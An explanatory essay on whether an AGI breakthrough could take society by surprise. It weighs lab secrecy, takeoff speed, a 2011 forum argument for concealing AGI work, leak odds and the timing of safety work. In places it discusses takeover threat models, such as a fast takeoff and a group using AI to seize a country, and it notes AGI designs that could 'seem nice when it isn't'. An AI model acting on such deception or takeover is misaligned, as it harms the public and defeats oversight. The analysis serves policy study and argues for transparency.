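# Could a Sudden AGI Breakthrough Take Society by Surprise, and What Would That Mean for Strategy?

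## What a surprise arrival of AGI would be

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. Several companies are trying to build one, and whichever succeeds will see the result before anyone else, so AGI could arrive without most of the world knowing. If a company had AGI on a Monday, who would know by Tuesday, and which of those people could act?

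In the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who once worked at OpenAI, guesses that hardly anyone would know at first that a company had built AGI. A few teams in a sealed-off part of the company would know, as would its leaders and security staff. Part of the White House probably would too, because a company that didn't tell the president would risk a shutdown once an employee talked. The Chinese government would very likely find out by spying. Kokotajlo expects the secrecy to last some months, while the company uses the system to build stronger ones. A few dozen people would be responsible for checking whether the system is trustworthy. He says his guess could be wrong if AGI had to learn from millions of exchanges with customers, because the company would then struggle to hide it.

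A government that knew about an AGI breakthrough would still have to decide how to respond. Jim Mitre of RAND, a US policy research institute, asked what the US government would do if a leading lab announced a model that could supply the equivalent of a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1 percent of humans, The Washington Times (2025) reported. To rehearse for such moments, RAND had run 52 two-hour exercises by October 2025, each playing out one of nine AGI crises, according to Rich Girven. In the scenario that RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes, the players read intelligence reports, argue over what they mean for national security and recommend a course to the president.

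### What counts as AGI

According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), Mark Gubrud first used the term in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, came up with it independently in 2001. Musser observes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that it was once a term for technical papers, but its meaning has since drifted. The strict definition above is Kokotajlo's. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) requires only that a system match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. On its scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

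The difference between those standards matters because most of the worry about a surprise comes from a system's ability to do frontier AI research. A system that equals the best humans at every cognitive task has that ability, but a well-educated adult usually doesn't. From here on, "AGI" without qualification refers to the stricter standard.

Loose use of the term also makes it unclear when AGI has arrived. Aguilera Briones argues in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) that whoever sets the working definition of AGI determines when anyone can say it has arrived. That moment affects company valuations and can trigger or delay regulation. A company could have a system that meets the strict definition and truthfully say that it falls short of another. It could also announce AGI too early, and a public that has heard several such announcements may ignore a true one.

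Some technology executives have already announced AGI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said AGI "has arrived", and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said "I do think we're there". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out that neither gave a definition or a test.

As of December 2026, no company has shown a system that equals the best humans at every cognitive task, but the gap has narrowed. Before its release, OpenAI's Astra could work for days and matched junior research staff on internal tests, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's Secretive Astra AI Can Work for Days and Invent New Knowledge* (2026). AI companies also have models that outsiders cannot use, some of which their own employees think are too unsafe to release, as Mills reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased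 AI models are too unsafe* (2026).

### How quickly superintelligence might follow

Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans in virtually every field, and takeoff is the transition to it from roughly human-level AI. The usual reason for expecting a fast takeoff is a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, which appears in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far outdid people at every intellectual activity could design better machines than people can, and those machines could design better ones still. He called the result an "intelligence explosion", and the phrase now covers any accelerating progress that comes from AI doing the research that produces better AI.

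In the book's fourth chapter, Bostrom, a philosopher, sorts takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries and leaves people time to adapt. A moderate one lasts months or years, which leaves time for some response but not enough to be very confident in it. A fast one lasts minutes, hours or days. "Nobody need even notice anything unusual before the game is already lost," Bostrom writes of the fast case. Legislatures and scientists need more than a few days to notice a problem, agree on what it is and act, so in a fast takeoff they would have only the laws, plans and safety methods that already existed.

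Bostrom thinks a fast or moderate takeoff likelier than a slow one, and sets out the reasoning with an equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Effort should grow once AI reaches human level, since success attracts money and researchers. It should grow faster still after what Bostrom calls the crossover, the point at which the system starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Recalcitrance might also fall. If a single missing insight had held the programmers up, then once they found it "the AI might leapfrog from below to radically above human level".

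None of this implies a takeoff of days without further assumptions. In the simplest case after crossover, effort is proportional to the system's intelligence and recalcitrance stays constant, so intelligence doubles at regular intervals. The equation doesn't determine how long those intervals are. Ten doublings multiply intelligence about a thousand times, which takes ten days if the interval is a day and ten years if it is a year.

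*Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, raises a different doubt, which is that the crossover may be a long way off. Suppose Google made searching the web 10% faster. Its own staff might spend 0.5% of their working hours on searches, so the company would save 0.05% of its time, and its next improvement would arrive 1.0005 times as fast. Feedback that weak would take a very long time to matter. The example is dated, though, because a system that matches junior research staff contributes far more to its makers' work than a search engine does. The debate now is over how much more it would have to contribute.

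Other writers define these speeds differently. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord call a takeoff fast even if it takes months. According to AI Impacts, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed calling a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. A takeoff could be slow by that test and still take much less time than the decades in Bostrom's definition.

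The speed of takeoff determines how much outsiders, meaning everyone without access to a developer's unreleased systems, lose by learning of AGI late. A six-month delay matters little if the takeoff lasts thirty years, but if it lasts a week, the takeoff will be over before they learn of it.

### Jumps, secrets and neglected evidence

One reason outsiders might find out about AGI late is that progress could jump. *Superintelligence FAQ* recounts that as late as September 2015 no computer had beaten a professional Go player in a fair game, but in March 2016 a program beat Lee Sedol, an 18-time world champion, by four games to one. If AGI came like that, its developers would have little notice themselves, and a law requiring them to share what they knew could not give the public much more. Preparations for a jump therefore need to be finished beforehand to be useful. The Federation of American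 Scientists' *January 2026 AGI Global Risk* (2026) describes a meeting where US lawmakers and experts looked for steps of this kind, which it calls "no-regrets" actions.

People disagree about how seriously to take jumps. *Which type of transformative AI will come first?* by the research organisation Forethought describes the extreme version, a "silent intelligence explosion" in which AI has modest effects until a breakthrough, and then the world suddenly faces superintelligence. Forethought suspects that people dwell on this path because it is easy to picture. It argues that technologies rarely improve in large jumps, so AI short of AGI should change a great deal first. If that is right, there will be a warning period before AGI, in which many people expect it soon and can act on that.

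A developer could deprive society of warning by concealing how capable its systems are. The Manhattan Project worked hard to stay hidden from Congress, partly for fear of losing its funding. Kokotajlo expects the leaders of an AGI project to have similar motives, since they would fear that the public would turn against them, competitors would race harder and the government would slow them down. In this case, the company's own test results contain the evidence, and the remedy is to disclose it. Kokotajlo would have companies publish their best internal scores once their systems pass a set threshold, and give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model still in internal use.

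People can also miss evidence that is public. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a risk report that it had an internal model better than Claude Mythos 5, then its top public model. Gizchina's *Anthropic's Secret Model 2 Beats Mythos 5* (2026) remarked that most people would skip such a report. People are also poor at foreseeing even the next few months. Forethought gives the example of 2020, when lockdowns in many Western countries went from unthinkable to normal in that time.

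AGI could also surprise people who judge AI's progress by GDP. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes a hypothetical economy with a small part that AI drives and a large part that it doesn't. The AI part grows faster and faster but barely affects total output until it is about to overtake the rest. Engineers would have seen AI improving for years, but people watching GDP would see almost no change before the upheaval.

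Disclosure rules do little to prevent surprises caused by neglect, because the evidence has already been disclosed. It helps to have an official whose job is to read the evidence, and superiors who will believe that official. If a government wrongly blames secrecy for such a surprise, it will pass a reporting law but still not read the reports.

### Whom it would surprise

"Society" is too coarse a term, because some groups may know about an AGI breakthrough before others do. Kokotajlo notes that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. A hostile government can therefore learn a secret that is kept from a country's own legislators.

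Even a company's own staff might not know it had built AGI. Kokotajlo expects AI companies to restrict internal access to information more tightly, and an AGI that automates research would reduce the number of employees who need to know about it. Other employees might know little more than customers do. Rival companies have one advantage, because a lab a few months behind the leader can guess at the leader's capabilities from those of its own next model.

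Some people in government would know about AGI before others. The White House might know when Congress does not, and an intelligence agency might know before either. Even officials who expect AGI might not know when it exists. Two members of Congress, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, took part in the January 2026 meeting, which discussed what warning signs to look for. They have thought about the possibility, but the timing could still surprise them if the secret were well kept.

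Independent researchers have the training to recognize signs of AGI but no access to unreleased systems. Access would only partly help, because the field has no clear framework for measuring progress toward AGI, according to Burnell and colleagues. Some companies now mention AGI in their formal statements to investors. The Motley Fool counted 29 companies that had used such language in filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission since 2023, according to WSB-TV's *Big companies are starting to mention smarter-than-human AI in their filings* (2026). That is a small share of the thousands that file, and these mentions reveal little about what systems a lab is running. Among the public, about a billion people use chatbots every week, by Forethought's figure, but they see only the AI that companies have chosen to release.

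An informed group consists of the people who expect or know of AGI before most others do, whether or not they are building it. It includes an engineer on the project, and might include a blogger who has read the public risk reports carefully.

Two claims about such a surprise are in dispute. The first is that outsiders would be unprepared for it. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to think so, because the world would have to settle very large questions far faster than its institutions were designed to. The second is that an informed group gains by keeping quiet. *Self-improving AGI*, a July 2011 post on the forum LessWrong, described an "element of surprise" that those in the know would hold over potential enemies and that its author would hate to lose. Keeping quiet could be a mistake even if outsiders were wholly unprepared, because the informed group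 might need their help.

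## The argument for keeping quiet, and the replies to it

*Self-improving AGI*, the July 2011 post about an "element of surprise", began as a comment on the LessWrong forum. Its author, who posted as Friendly-HI, had a background in psychology and did not intend to build an AI. Many of the forum's readers hoped that somebody would build a "friendly" AGI, one that reliably acts in humanity's interest, before somebody careless built an unfriendly one. They didn't much like the post, and Friendly-HI soon complained that its score kept hovering just above zero and that nobody had properly rebutted it.

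The post wanders a good deal, but the argument is roughly this:

1. Self-improving AGI could appear very quickly.
2. When it does, only the people who already expect it will be ready.
3. Most of the public will refuse to consent to AGI once they understand what it is.
4. Opposition would hurt a well-meant AGI project more than apathy would.
5. So as AGI becomes credible, the people who expect it should limit what they tell the public.

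Friendly-HI thought public outreach was "most probably fine right now", because people who dismissed AGI as science fiction wouldn't bother to oppose it, and anyone the outreach persuaded might help. The time to reconsider would come in "perhaps a decade or so". At that point, Friendly-HI wanted a "semi-covert international effort" modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its members would pretend to be working on roughly human-level AI and leave out that it could improve itself. Misleading people in this way is harder to defend than declining to give interviews.

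The argument for keeping quiet works only if the public would learn about AGI mainly from the people who expect it. Friendly-HI gives a reason to doubt this, predicting that advances in robotics and other technologies will make people more aware of AGI and perhaps afraid of it. In that case, the public would become alarmed even if a few hundred forum members kept quiet, and the members would have lost their chance to influence how people responded. Going quiet once people started taking the group seriously would also be too late, because it would have spoken freely until then and anyone curious could look up its old posts.

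To argue that the public would refuse, Friendly-HI cited polls in which about 40% of Americans believed in creationism, down from 45% thirty years earlier, and another 40% thought God had guided evolution. One commenter asked what such beliefs had to do with plans to build an AI. That objection seems right to me. The polls show that people are slow to abandon old beliefs, but most people in 2011 had no old beliefs about AGI. Another commenter recalled that people were quite enthusiastic about nuclear weapons at first.

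The post's own example supports the same conclusion. Critics had warned that CERN's new particle collider might destroy the world, but the public mostly ignored them because enough physicists could honestly say it wouldn't. Friendly-HI thought most possible AGIs would "tear humanity to shreds" if their builders didn't know what they were doing, so honest experts couldn't give the same reassurance about AGI. In 2011 all this was guesswork, because hardly anyone outside the field had heard the case and reacted to it.

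### Errors, warnings and trust

In a reply to *Self-improving AGI*, a commenter called JoshuaZ argued that a secret project would make more mistakes. Almost all code contains errors, and the number falls as more people read it. Cryptographers therefore assume that an unpublished system is insecure. If the first AGI might quickly take control of everything, its builders need that checking more than anyone.

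Friendly-HI answered that nobody develops biological weapons as an open-source project, and that someone could steal an AGI project's code and release an unsafe version. Another commenter added that well-tested cryptographic code went through many flawed versions that people ran. People might not get the chance to replace a flawed AGI as they can a flawed cipher.

These answers are good reasons to guard the code, but not to hide the project. A developer can announce that it is building AGI, let chosen outsiders inspect the system under supervision, and still publish none of the code. Kokotajlo's case against secret training leads to a similar arrangement. Outsiders who don't know a project exists can't ask to inspect it, so the worry about errors counts heavily against the covert effort that Friendly-HI wanted.

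JoshuaZ also pointed out that secretive teams don't warn each other. Suppose three teams each discover a different way an AGI could seem nice when it isn't. If they share what they know, they can avoid all three problems, but if they work in secret, each team knows about only one. Friendly-HI thought an international project would solve this by bringing the best researchers together. That would help those who joined, but the careless teams, which need the warnings most, would probably be outside it. Advocates of openness face a difficulty too, because anyone who warns that a certain design is dangerous also reveals that it works.

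JoshuaZ argued that if people even suspected a project of lying about what its AGI could do, they would be much less likely to trust its other claims. JoshuaZ added that Friendly-HI would now be a liability to any AGI project, because the post gave people a reason to doubt that an open project was really open. Friendly-HI accepted the general point and went further, saying the backlash would be "absolutely fatal" if someone revealed that a supposedly human-level AI was really a self-improving one.

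This is a large concession, because secrecy was supposed to protect the project from opposition, and its own advocate thought that discovery would bring the worst opposition of all. A secret project therefore relies on nobody finding out. Speaking openly brings some opposition early, while the project can still answer critics and change its plans.

### Recruits, money and criticism

One commenter argued that secrecy helps a project that is already right about everything and has all the money it needs, because it reduces interference. Any other project, in the commenter's view, loses funding, people who could find its mistakes and people to discuss its ideas with.

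The Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit that worked on friendly AI, failed that test in 2011. According to notes from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (2011), the institute's researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was turning his online essays into two marketable books. He also planned to attend a conference on AGI at Google, hoping to make the connections he would need to assemble a team later. In 2013, he told Open Philanthropy that the strategy was to gather people who could map out the theoretical problems and "find enough money to fund them" (Open Philanthropy, 2013).

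Publicity had already brought the institute at least one valuable ally. In a transcribed conversation (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, said the institute was the first group to bring the problem of friendly AI to his attention. He knew little of its research and thought pointing out the problem was by far its most important contribution. He also said the AI developers he had talked to weren't necessarily aware of the issues. So if people who worry about AGI keep quiet, some of the people building it may never hear their concerns.

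Openness also brought the institute criticism. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* objected that its case for developing a theory of friendliness skipped important steps and made major unjustified assumptions. The critic had suspected this from the start, but for a long time blamed their own limited understanding of the issues and talked to many supporters and sceptics. Criticism of this kind takes years to develop and requires something to read, so a group that publishes nothing is unlikely to get any.

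The loss of outside criticism is the part of this reply that still applies most to a company with billions of dollars and thousands of staff. Such a company doesn't need a forum post to find engineers or investors. But it can still be wrong, and its employees have careers and shareholdings that could make them slow to see a flaw in the plan.

### Opponents as a brake

Friendly-HI assumed that opposition to AI is bad for anyone who wants friendly AI. Several commenters on *Self-improving AGI* disagreed. One wrote, "I think, mostly, the anti-AI crazies are on our side." Another expected that political pressure would slow down groups that would otherwise be "too quick and sloppy" and make engineers add safety features in anticipation of complaints, but conceded that the engineers' managers would add marketing too.

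The reasoning can be written as an inequality, where U stands for how good an outcome is:

U(no AI) − U(unfriendly AI) >> U(friendly AI) − U(no AI)

The inequality means that an unfriendly AGI would do far more harm than a friendly one would do good. If the harm were ten times as great as the benefit, opposition would be worthwhile as long as it lowered the chance of a friendly AGI by less than ten percentage points for every point it lowered the chance of an unfriendly one. Someone who accepts the inequality should tolerate a good deal of interference with their own project.

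Whether opposition to AGI projects helps depends on which projects it stops. Protesters and regulators can most easily reach those that are open about their work. A commenter warned that people who oppose openly friendly projects should consider whether they'd like a world in which only secret ones remain. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argued that developers who don't insist on friendliness would probably beat those who want to prove their design friendly first. If so, pressure would be harmful if it fell mainly on careful developers, but could be very useful if it also reached careless ones.

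*Snowdenizing UFAI*, a December 2013 post, aimed to slow down careless projects that hide, and named the American defence and intelligence agencies as a leading candidate to build AGI. (The title refers to Edward Snowden, who had leaked classified documents earlier that year.) It focused on the risk of a leak rather than the leak itself, which could backfire, since a government that lost its secrecy might hurry to keep its lead. The risk of exposure might make people wary of joining or approving a reckless project, so what Friendly-HI feared for a good project could be a defence against a bad one. Outsiders can't tell which kind of hidden project they are dealing with, so they have good reason to want all of them exposed.

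### Consent

In an addition to the post, Friendly-HI considered whether a small group would be entitled to keep quiet even if silence worked perfectly. As Friendly-HI saw it, either the public's verdict on AGI is binding and AGI's supporters must persuade a majority of people worldwide, or it isn't and public opinion is just something to manage. Friendly-HI thought persuading the world was impossible and chose the second course, writing that people "don't get a say in weapons development" and that we should be glad they don't.

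One commenter suggested representative democracy, in which each community could send a few delegates to argue for its interests, so that only a tiny fraction of people would need to master the subject. Friendly-HI replied that elections reward rhetoric more than intelligence. Another commenter asked whether it wasn't better for people to know about AGI and forbid it, or watch it very closely, than for some group to develop it in obscurity and botch it.

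Friendly-HI's choice leaves out most of the ways societies approve dangerous things. A regulator can refuse a new drug or a nuclear reactor without a world referendum, and the regulator answers to a government that voters can remove. The difficulty of a global vote is therefore a poor reason to have no outside approval at all. Even the CERN-like project would need backing from governments, which would have to know what they were backing.

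Friendly-HI expected the public to firmly refuse AGI, which makes the problem worse, because keeping quiet was then a way to avoid hearing that answer. If the public would probably agree, a group that kept quiet would only be skipping a formality. Better evidence that people would refuse makes secrecy more useful to the project but harder to justify to everyone else.

A defender could say that refusal isn't a real option, because if the careful group stops, a careless one will build AGI instead. If true, that would matter, but the public would still have a choice between builders, or between a race and an attempt to halt it. It is no clearer why a group that nobody appointed should make that choice alone.

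### Who could use a surprise

An element of surprise is useful only to people who can act on it. One commenter wondered what harm discussion could do. The commenter meant talking about AGI, while Friendly-HI meant working on it. The commenter pointed out, "We don't have any specific project on our hands."

Some people hoped to build the first AGI themselves. In Open Philanthropy's 2013 notes, Yudkowsky's view was that civilisation wasn't handling the friendliness of AI on its own, so the mission was to "just go do it". A group that means to build the first AGI has some reason to worry about enemies. A forecaster, academic or civil servant who expects AGI but has no system to run has much less reason to. Such a person can influence the outcome mainly by telling others, and keeping quiet would protect some company's lead.

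The argument also depends on the group being right about when AGI will arrive and whether its design is safe. If AGI takes longer than the group expects, its silence will have wasted some years of possible recruitment. Silence would also keep people who might have stopped an unsafe project from knowing about it.

### How long a secret lasts

Even a group that is right and able to build AGI has to keep its secret. Suppose it has 20 members, each with an independent 5% chance of speaking out in any given year. The chance that they all stay silent for the year is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one speaks out is about 64%. With 50 members, that chance rises to about 92%.

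The 5% figure is only an illustration, so it is worth seeing what happens with more discreet members and longer periods:

| Members | Yearly chance that each speaks | Chance of a leak in three months | In one year | In five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% | 23% | 64% | 99% |
| 50 | 5% | 47% | 92% | over 99% |
| 20 | 1% | 5% | 18% | 63% |
| 50 | 1% | 12% | 39% | 92% |

For 50 people to have a 90% chance of keeping a secret for a year, each person's chance of revealing it that year would have to be about 0.2%.

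Real people don't decide independently whether to leak. The same scandal might move several members to speak, or the same loyalty might restrain them all. If leaks cluster like this, the chance of at least one is lower than in the table. But the table leaves out spies, stolen laptops and careless remarks, which would raise the chance. It also treats every leak as damaging, when the public might not believe the person who speaks. In 2011, for example, a LessWrong reader who revealed that some people on the forum expected AGI would have caused no stir.

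By these numbers, the chance of keeping a secret depends heavily on how long it must be kept. A company where 20 people know about a finished system has a fair chance of hiding it for three months, but a movement has almost no chance of hiding its expectations and intentions for a decade unless its members are extraordinarily discreet. Friendly-HI's proposal was closer to the second case, and it needed to bring in researchers from all over the world.

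### Attention hazards

The risk of helping someone do harm is a better argument for discretion than the fear of angry crowds. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. One kind is the attention hazard, where the danger comes from drawing attention to certain facts, even if the facts are already public. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from and must search for a good one. If a country's experts talk constantly about defending against viral weapons, they suggest to an enemy that viruses are promising weapons.

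The corresponding worry about AGI is that a general or an investor who is warned that a machine could soon outthink every rival may want to own it. Friendly-HI feared that publicity would create opponents, but it could also create competitors, who would be a problem even for people who welcome opposition as a way to slow AGI development.

Bostrom doesn't conclude that people should keep ideas secret. He notes that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who sees someone trying to conceal an idea may infer that it is valuable. When Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by Peter Wright, it became a bestseller. A forum that had discussed self-improving AI for years and then abruptly stopped might have had a similar effect on anyone watching.

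The hazard also changes over time. Bostrom warns against assuming that further talk about a public idea is harmless, since it can make the idea more prominent. In 2011 a persuasive lecture on AGI might have brought a new competitor into the field. But now that the head of Nvidia has publicly declared that AGI has arrived, one more essay about its power will alert very few people. A person could reasonably withhold particular technical findings, such as which training method produced an unexpected gain, and still say loudly that AGI may be near.

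### The unilateralist's curse

Who should decide whether to speak? Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several well-meaning people, any one of whom can take an action that affects everybody. Each makes an independent estimate of whether the action would do good, and goes ahead if the answer is yes. If the action is really harmful, one person's mistake is enough for it to happen. With N people, each of whom has a chance p of making that mistake, the chance that somebody acts is

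P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

This is the same formula as for the leak. Suppose the true value of the action is −1, and people's errors in estimating it follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. One person acting alone would wrongly go ahead about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one does is about 50%, and with 20 it is 97%. This happens even though nobody in the model is selfish or biased, because the most optimistic person decides for everyone. Similarly, the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) starts from the same comparison, noting that the winner may have paid too much by every other bidder's estimate.

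The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced such a decision in 1939, when he realised that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an enormous explosion. According to Bostrom and colleagues, he vowed to tell no one. Once war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which started Britain's bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after deciding that he had overestimated the German threat. Staying silent might not have achieved much, because he had correctly guessed that other scientists were doing similar experiments.

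Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position become less willing to act alone, by enough to cancel the bias. They can do this by requiring a higher estimate of the action's value before acting. In an example where the typical error is 1, two people should each act only if they put the value above 0.54, and four people only if they put it above 1. They could also take a vote or compare their evidence.

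The unilateralist's curse is a reason to keep quiet about an alarming result. A researcher who is about to announce one, and knows that ten equally informed colleagues have chosen not to, should consider what they may have noticed. But building AGI in secret is also acting alone, with much larger consequences. If several companies could each switch on a powerful system, the one most optimistic about its safety will tend to go first. Secrecy makes misplaced optimism harder to catch, because hidden projects can't compare evidence and may not know that the others exist. The curse is therefore a stronger argument against building AGI covertly than against talking about it.

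There are doubts about the principle itself. In an earlier draft of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) admit that it seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church, which they find embarrassing. They suggest that scholars in his day were far too deferential for other reasons, so a little rashness helped correct for this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* is less apologetic, and observes that people tend to bring up the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting.

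The draft also discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret American history of the Vietnam War. Most officials with access to the papers presumably opposed leaking them, so a vote among those officials would have kept the papers secret. Bostrom and colleagues reply that the vote might include people outside that circle, many of whom would have wanted the leak. An AGI project raises the same question of who should get a vote. Twenty insiders might vote 19 to one for secrecy, but that vote would leave out nearly everyone the AGI would affect.

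## How expected surprise changes what is worth doing early

A person who expects AGI before most others do has to choose what to work on and whether to talk about it. The best choices depend on how much warning everyone else will get.

If there is a warning period, other people will probably do the most urgent work during it. Anyone who does that work ten years earlier mostly replaces somebody who would have done it later, and may do it badly because it is hard to see so far ahead what needs doing. People working early would do better to choose work that takes a long time, such as building institutions or tackling technical problems that more people couldn't solve any faster later.

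If AGI is going to surprise nearly everyone, only a small group will ever prepare for it. Because few others will join later, that group should do the urgent work itself, even if it has to guess what the first AGI will be like.

### A worked example

The numbers here are invented, to illustrate the argument. Suppose other people will complete some urgent task with probability 0.9 if they get a warning period and 0.1 if they don't. If the chance of a warning period is w, the chance that they complete the task is

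0.9w + 0.1(1 − w)

With a 90% chance of warning, others complete the task with probability 0.82, so someone who is certain to succeed at it now adds 0.18 to the chance that it gets done. With a 20% chance of warning, that probability falls to 0.26, and doing the task now adds 0.74, about four times as much.

An early attempt may fail. If it has a 50% chance of working, and others try just as hard whenever it fails, both gains fall by half. But others might not try as hard, perhaps because they assume somebody has solved the problem or because funders won't pay for it twice. If the early attempt puts everyone else off, the chance that the task gets done is 0.5, which is better than 0.26 but much worse than 0.82.

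| Early attempt | Change with a 90% chance of warning | Change with a 20% chance of warning |
|---|---|---|
| Certain to succeed | +0.18 | +0.74 |
| Succeeds half the time, others still try | +0.09 | +0.37 |
| Succeeds half the time, others stay away | −0.32 | +0.24 |

By contrast, others will complete a slow task, such as negotiating a treaty, with probability 0.1 whether or not they get a warning, because they will start too late. An early attempt with a 50% chance of success therefore adds 0.45 to the probability that the treaty is completed. If a warning is likely, an early attempt at the urgent task adds only 0.09, so that task would have to be five times as important as the treaty to be the better choice. If a warning is unlikely, it need only be about 1.2 times as important.

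It can therefore be worth finding out how likely a warning is before choosing. Suppose the urgent task is twice as important as the treaty, and the chance of a warning seems equally likely to be 90% or 20%. Someone who must choose without knowing which figure is right does best with the urgent task, which yields 0.46 on average, counting the treaty as worth 1. Someone who learns the right figure first and picks the better task in each case gets about 0.60. Some of the relevant questions, such as how often technologies jump, are fairly cheap to study. Yet the careers organisation 80,000 Hours pointed out that climate change had prompted hundreds of millions of dollars of prediction research and AI had not.

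### Work that only early people can do

Before a warning period starts, people can also recruit others to the field. In a 2014 paper on the timing of work to reduce existential risk, Ord recommended putting more effort over the following decade into choosing a direction, improving skills and growing the field. Direct work could come later, when more people would be able to do it and they would know more.

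Cotton-Barratt pointed out a gap in this plan in *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015). If AGI arrives soon, only people already in the field will be able to work on its risks, whereas many more people could if it arrives late. He argued that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the effort spent on it. Going from 10 researcher-years to 20 then helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000, so an extra year of work is worth most on the problem that will get the least work in total.

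His first model counts only the direct value of the work:

value of work on early AGI / value of work on late AGI = (p_soon / p_late) × (n_soon / n_late) × (r_late / r_soon)

Here p is the probability of each scenario, n is how relevant today's work would be to it, and r is the total effort it will ever receive. "Soon" meant within 20 years, and "late" meant in the 50 years after that. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates of each ratio from colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to about 3.3. By these medians, extra work on early AGI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AGI, even though his colleagues thought early AGI much less likely.

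His other model assumes that work attracts more work, so a field that is 1% larger today stays 1% larger permanently. Work on the early scenario then gains an advantage only from past neglect, not future neglect. The late scenario had received about three times as much work, so the ratio is 0.22 × 3, or 0.66, which makes work on late AGI about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AGI.

Cotton-Barratt thought the truth lay between the two results and leaned weakly towards more work on early AGI. The inputs are very uncertain, though. Multiplying the lowest estimates in the direct model gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150. The inputs are also old. The "soon" period ends in 2035, and someone who now thinks AGI is as likely before then as in the following 50 years would replace 0.22 with 1, raising the results to 15 and 3. But far more people now work on AI that might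 arrive soon than did in 2015, which would lower both figures.

He also suspected that people avoid this work because they hate looking silly. If someone spends twenty years preparing for an event that has a 1% chance of happening, there is a 99% chance they will seem to have wasted those years.

Waiting to spend also has risks. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concluded that donors should probably be spending more now. It counted the FTX Foundation among the crucial funders, but the foundation's money vanished when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt in November 2022.

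### What can wait

Some urgent work might be left to AI itself. If a system that reliably does what people want will outperform every human researcher, much of what researchers do before then will hardly matter. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Forethought accepts this argument for some problems. For example, it expects nanotechnology to come late and sees limited value in preparing for it now, beyond having a few people who understand it.

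Other problems will arrive before any AI can solve them. For example, a group might use moderately capable AI to take over a country. Nobody could then use a superintelligence to undo the coup, because the group would control the superintelligence.

Institutions also take time to change. Treaties take years to negotiate, and politicians and chief executives usually hold their posts for years, so whoever is in office when an intelligence explosion begins will probably still be there when it ends. Forethought illustrates the problem by imagining the last hundred years of technology squeezed into ten. The Cuban missile crisis would then have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that even a 24-hour limit would have led to a much riskier course.

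Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will build superintelligence first. The United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it gets there first. Both might sign, since most governments would prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's power to a 20% chance of all of it. Once one of them has built superintelligence, it has no reason to sign. The main difficulty is making the promise binding on a country that could soon ignore anyone, which Forethought admits would be very challenging.

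AI researchers have a similar deadline. They can influence companies by refusing to work for the reckless ones, but they lose most of that influence once AI can do their jobs.

These tasks are all slow, like the treaty in the worked example, so they are worth starting early even if AGI will come with plenty of warning. If it won't, the few people who can do them are also needed for the urgent work.

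### A world like today's, or a transformed one

How much warning people get also affects what the world will look like when AGI arrives. On the "silent" path that Forethought describes, AGI arrives in a world much like today's, where the same kinds of institutions are in charge and few people have thought about the problem. In that case, Forethought would prioritize preparing AI systems to do safety research, and perhaps arranging a coordinated slowdown. Most other preparations could wait for superintelligence.

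On another path, the "turbocharged economy", AI first speeds up growth and research across many industries. It creates new billionaires and puts many people out of work. By the time anyone can build AGI, AI is a leading political issue and different people may be in power. A plan that needs strong political support might succeed here, though it would be hopeless on the silent path. But a detailed plan for today's ministries could be useless, and governments might be struggling to keep up with private companies.

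Forethought considers the case for betting on the silent path anyway. Few others would be working on the problem, so each person would have more influence, and the world would have changed little, so they could predict the conditions they'd face. Forethought finds this argument unconvincing, partly because the specific proposals for that path often seem underwhelming. In the terms of the worked example, others would leave much of the work undone, but an early attempt would have much less than a 50% chance of success.

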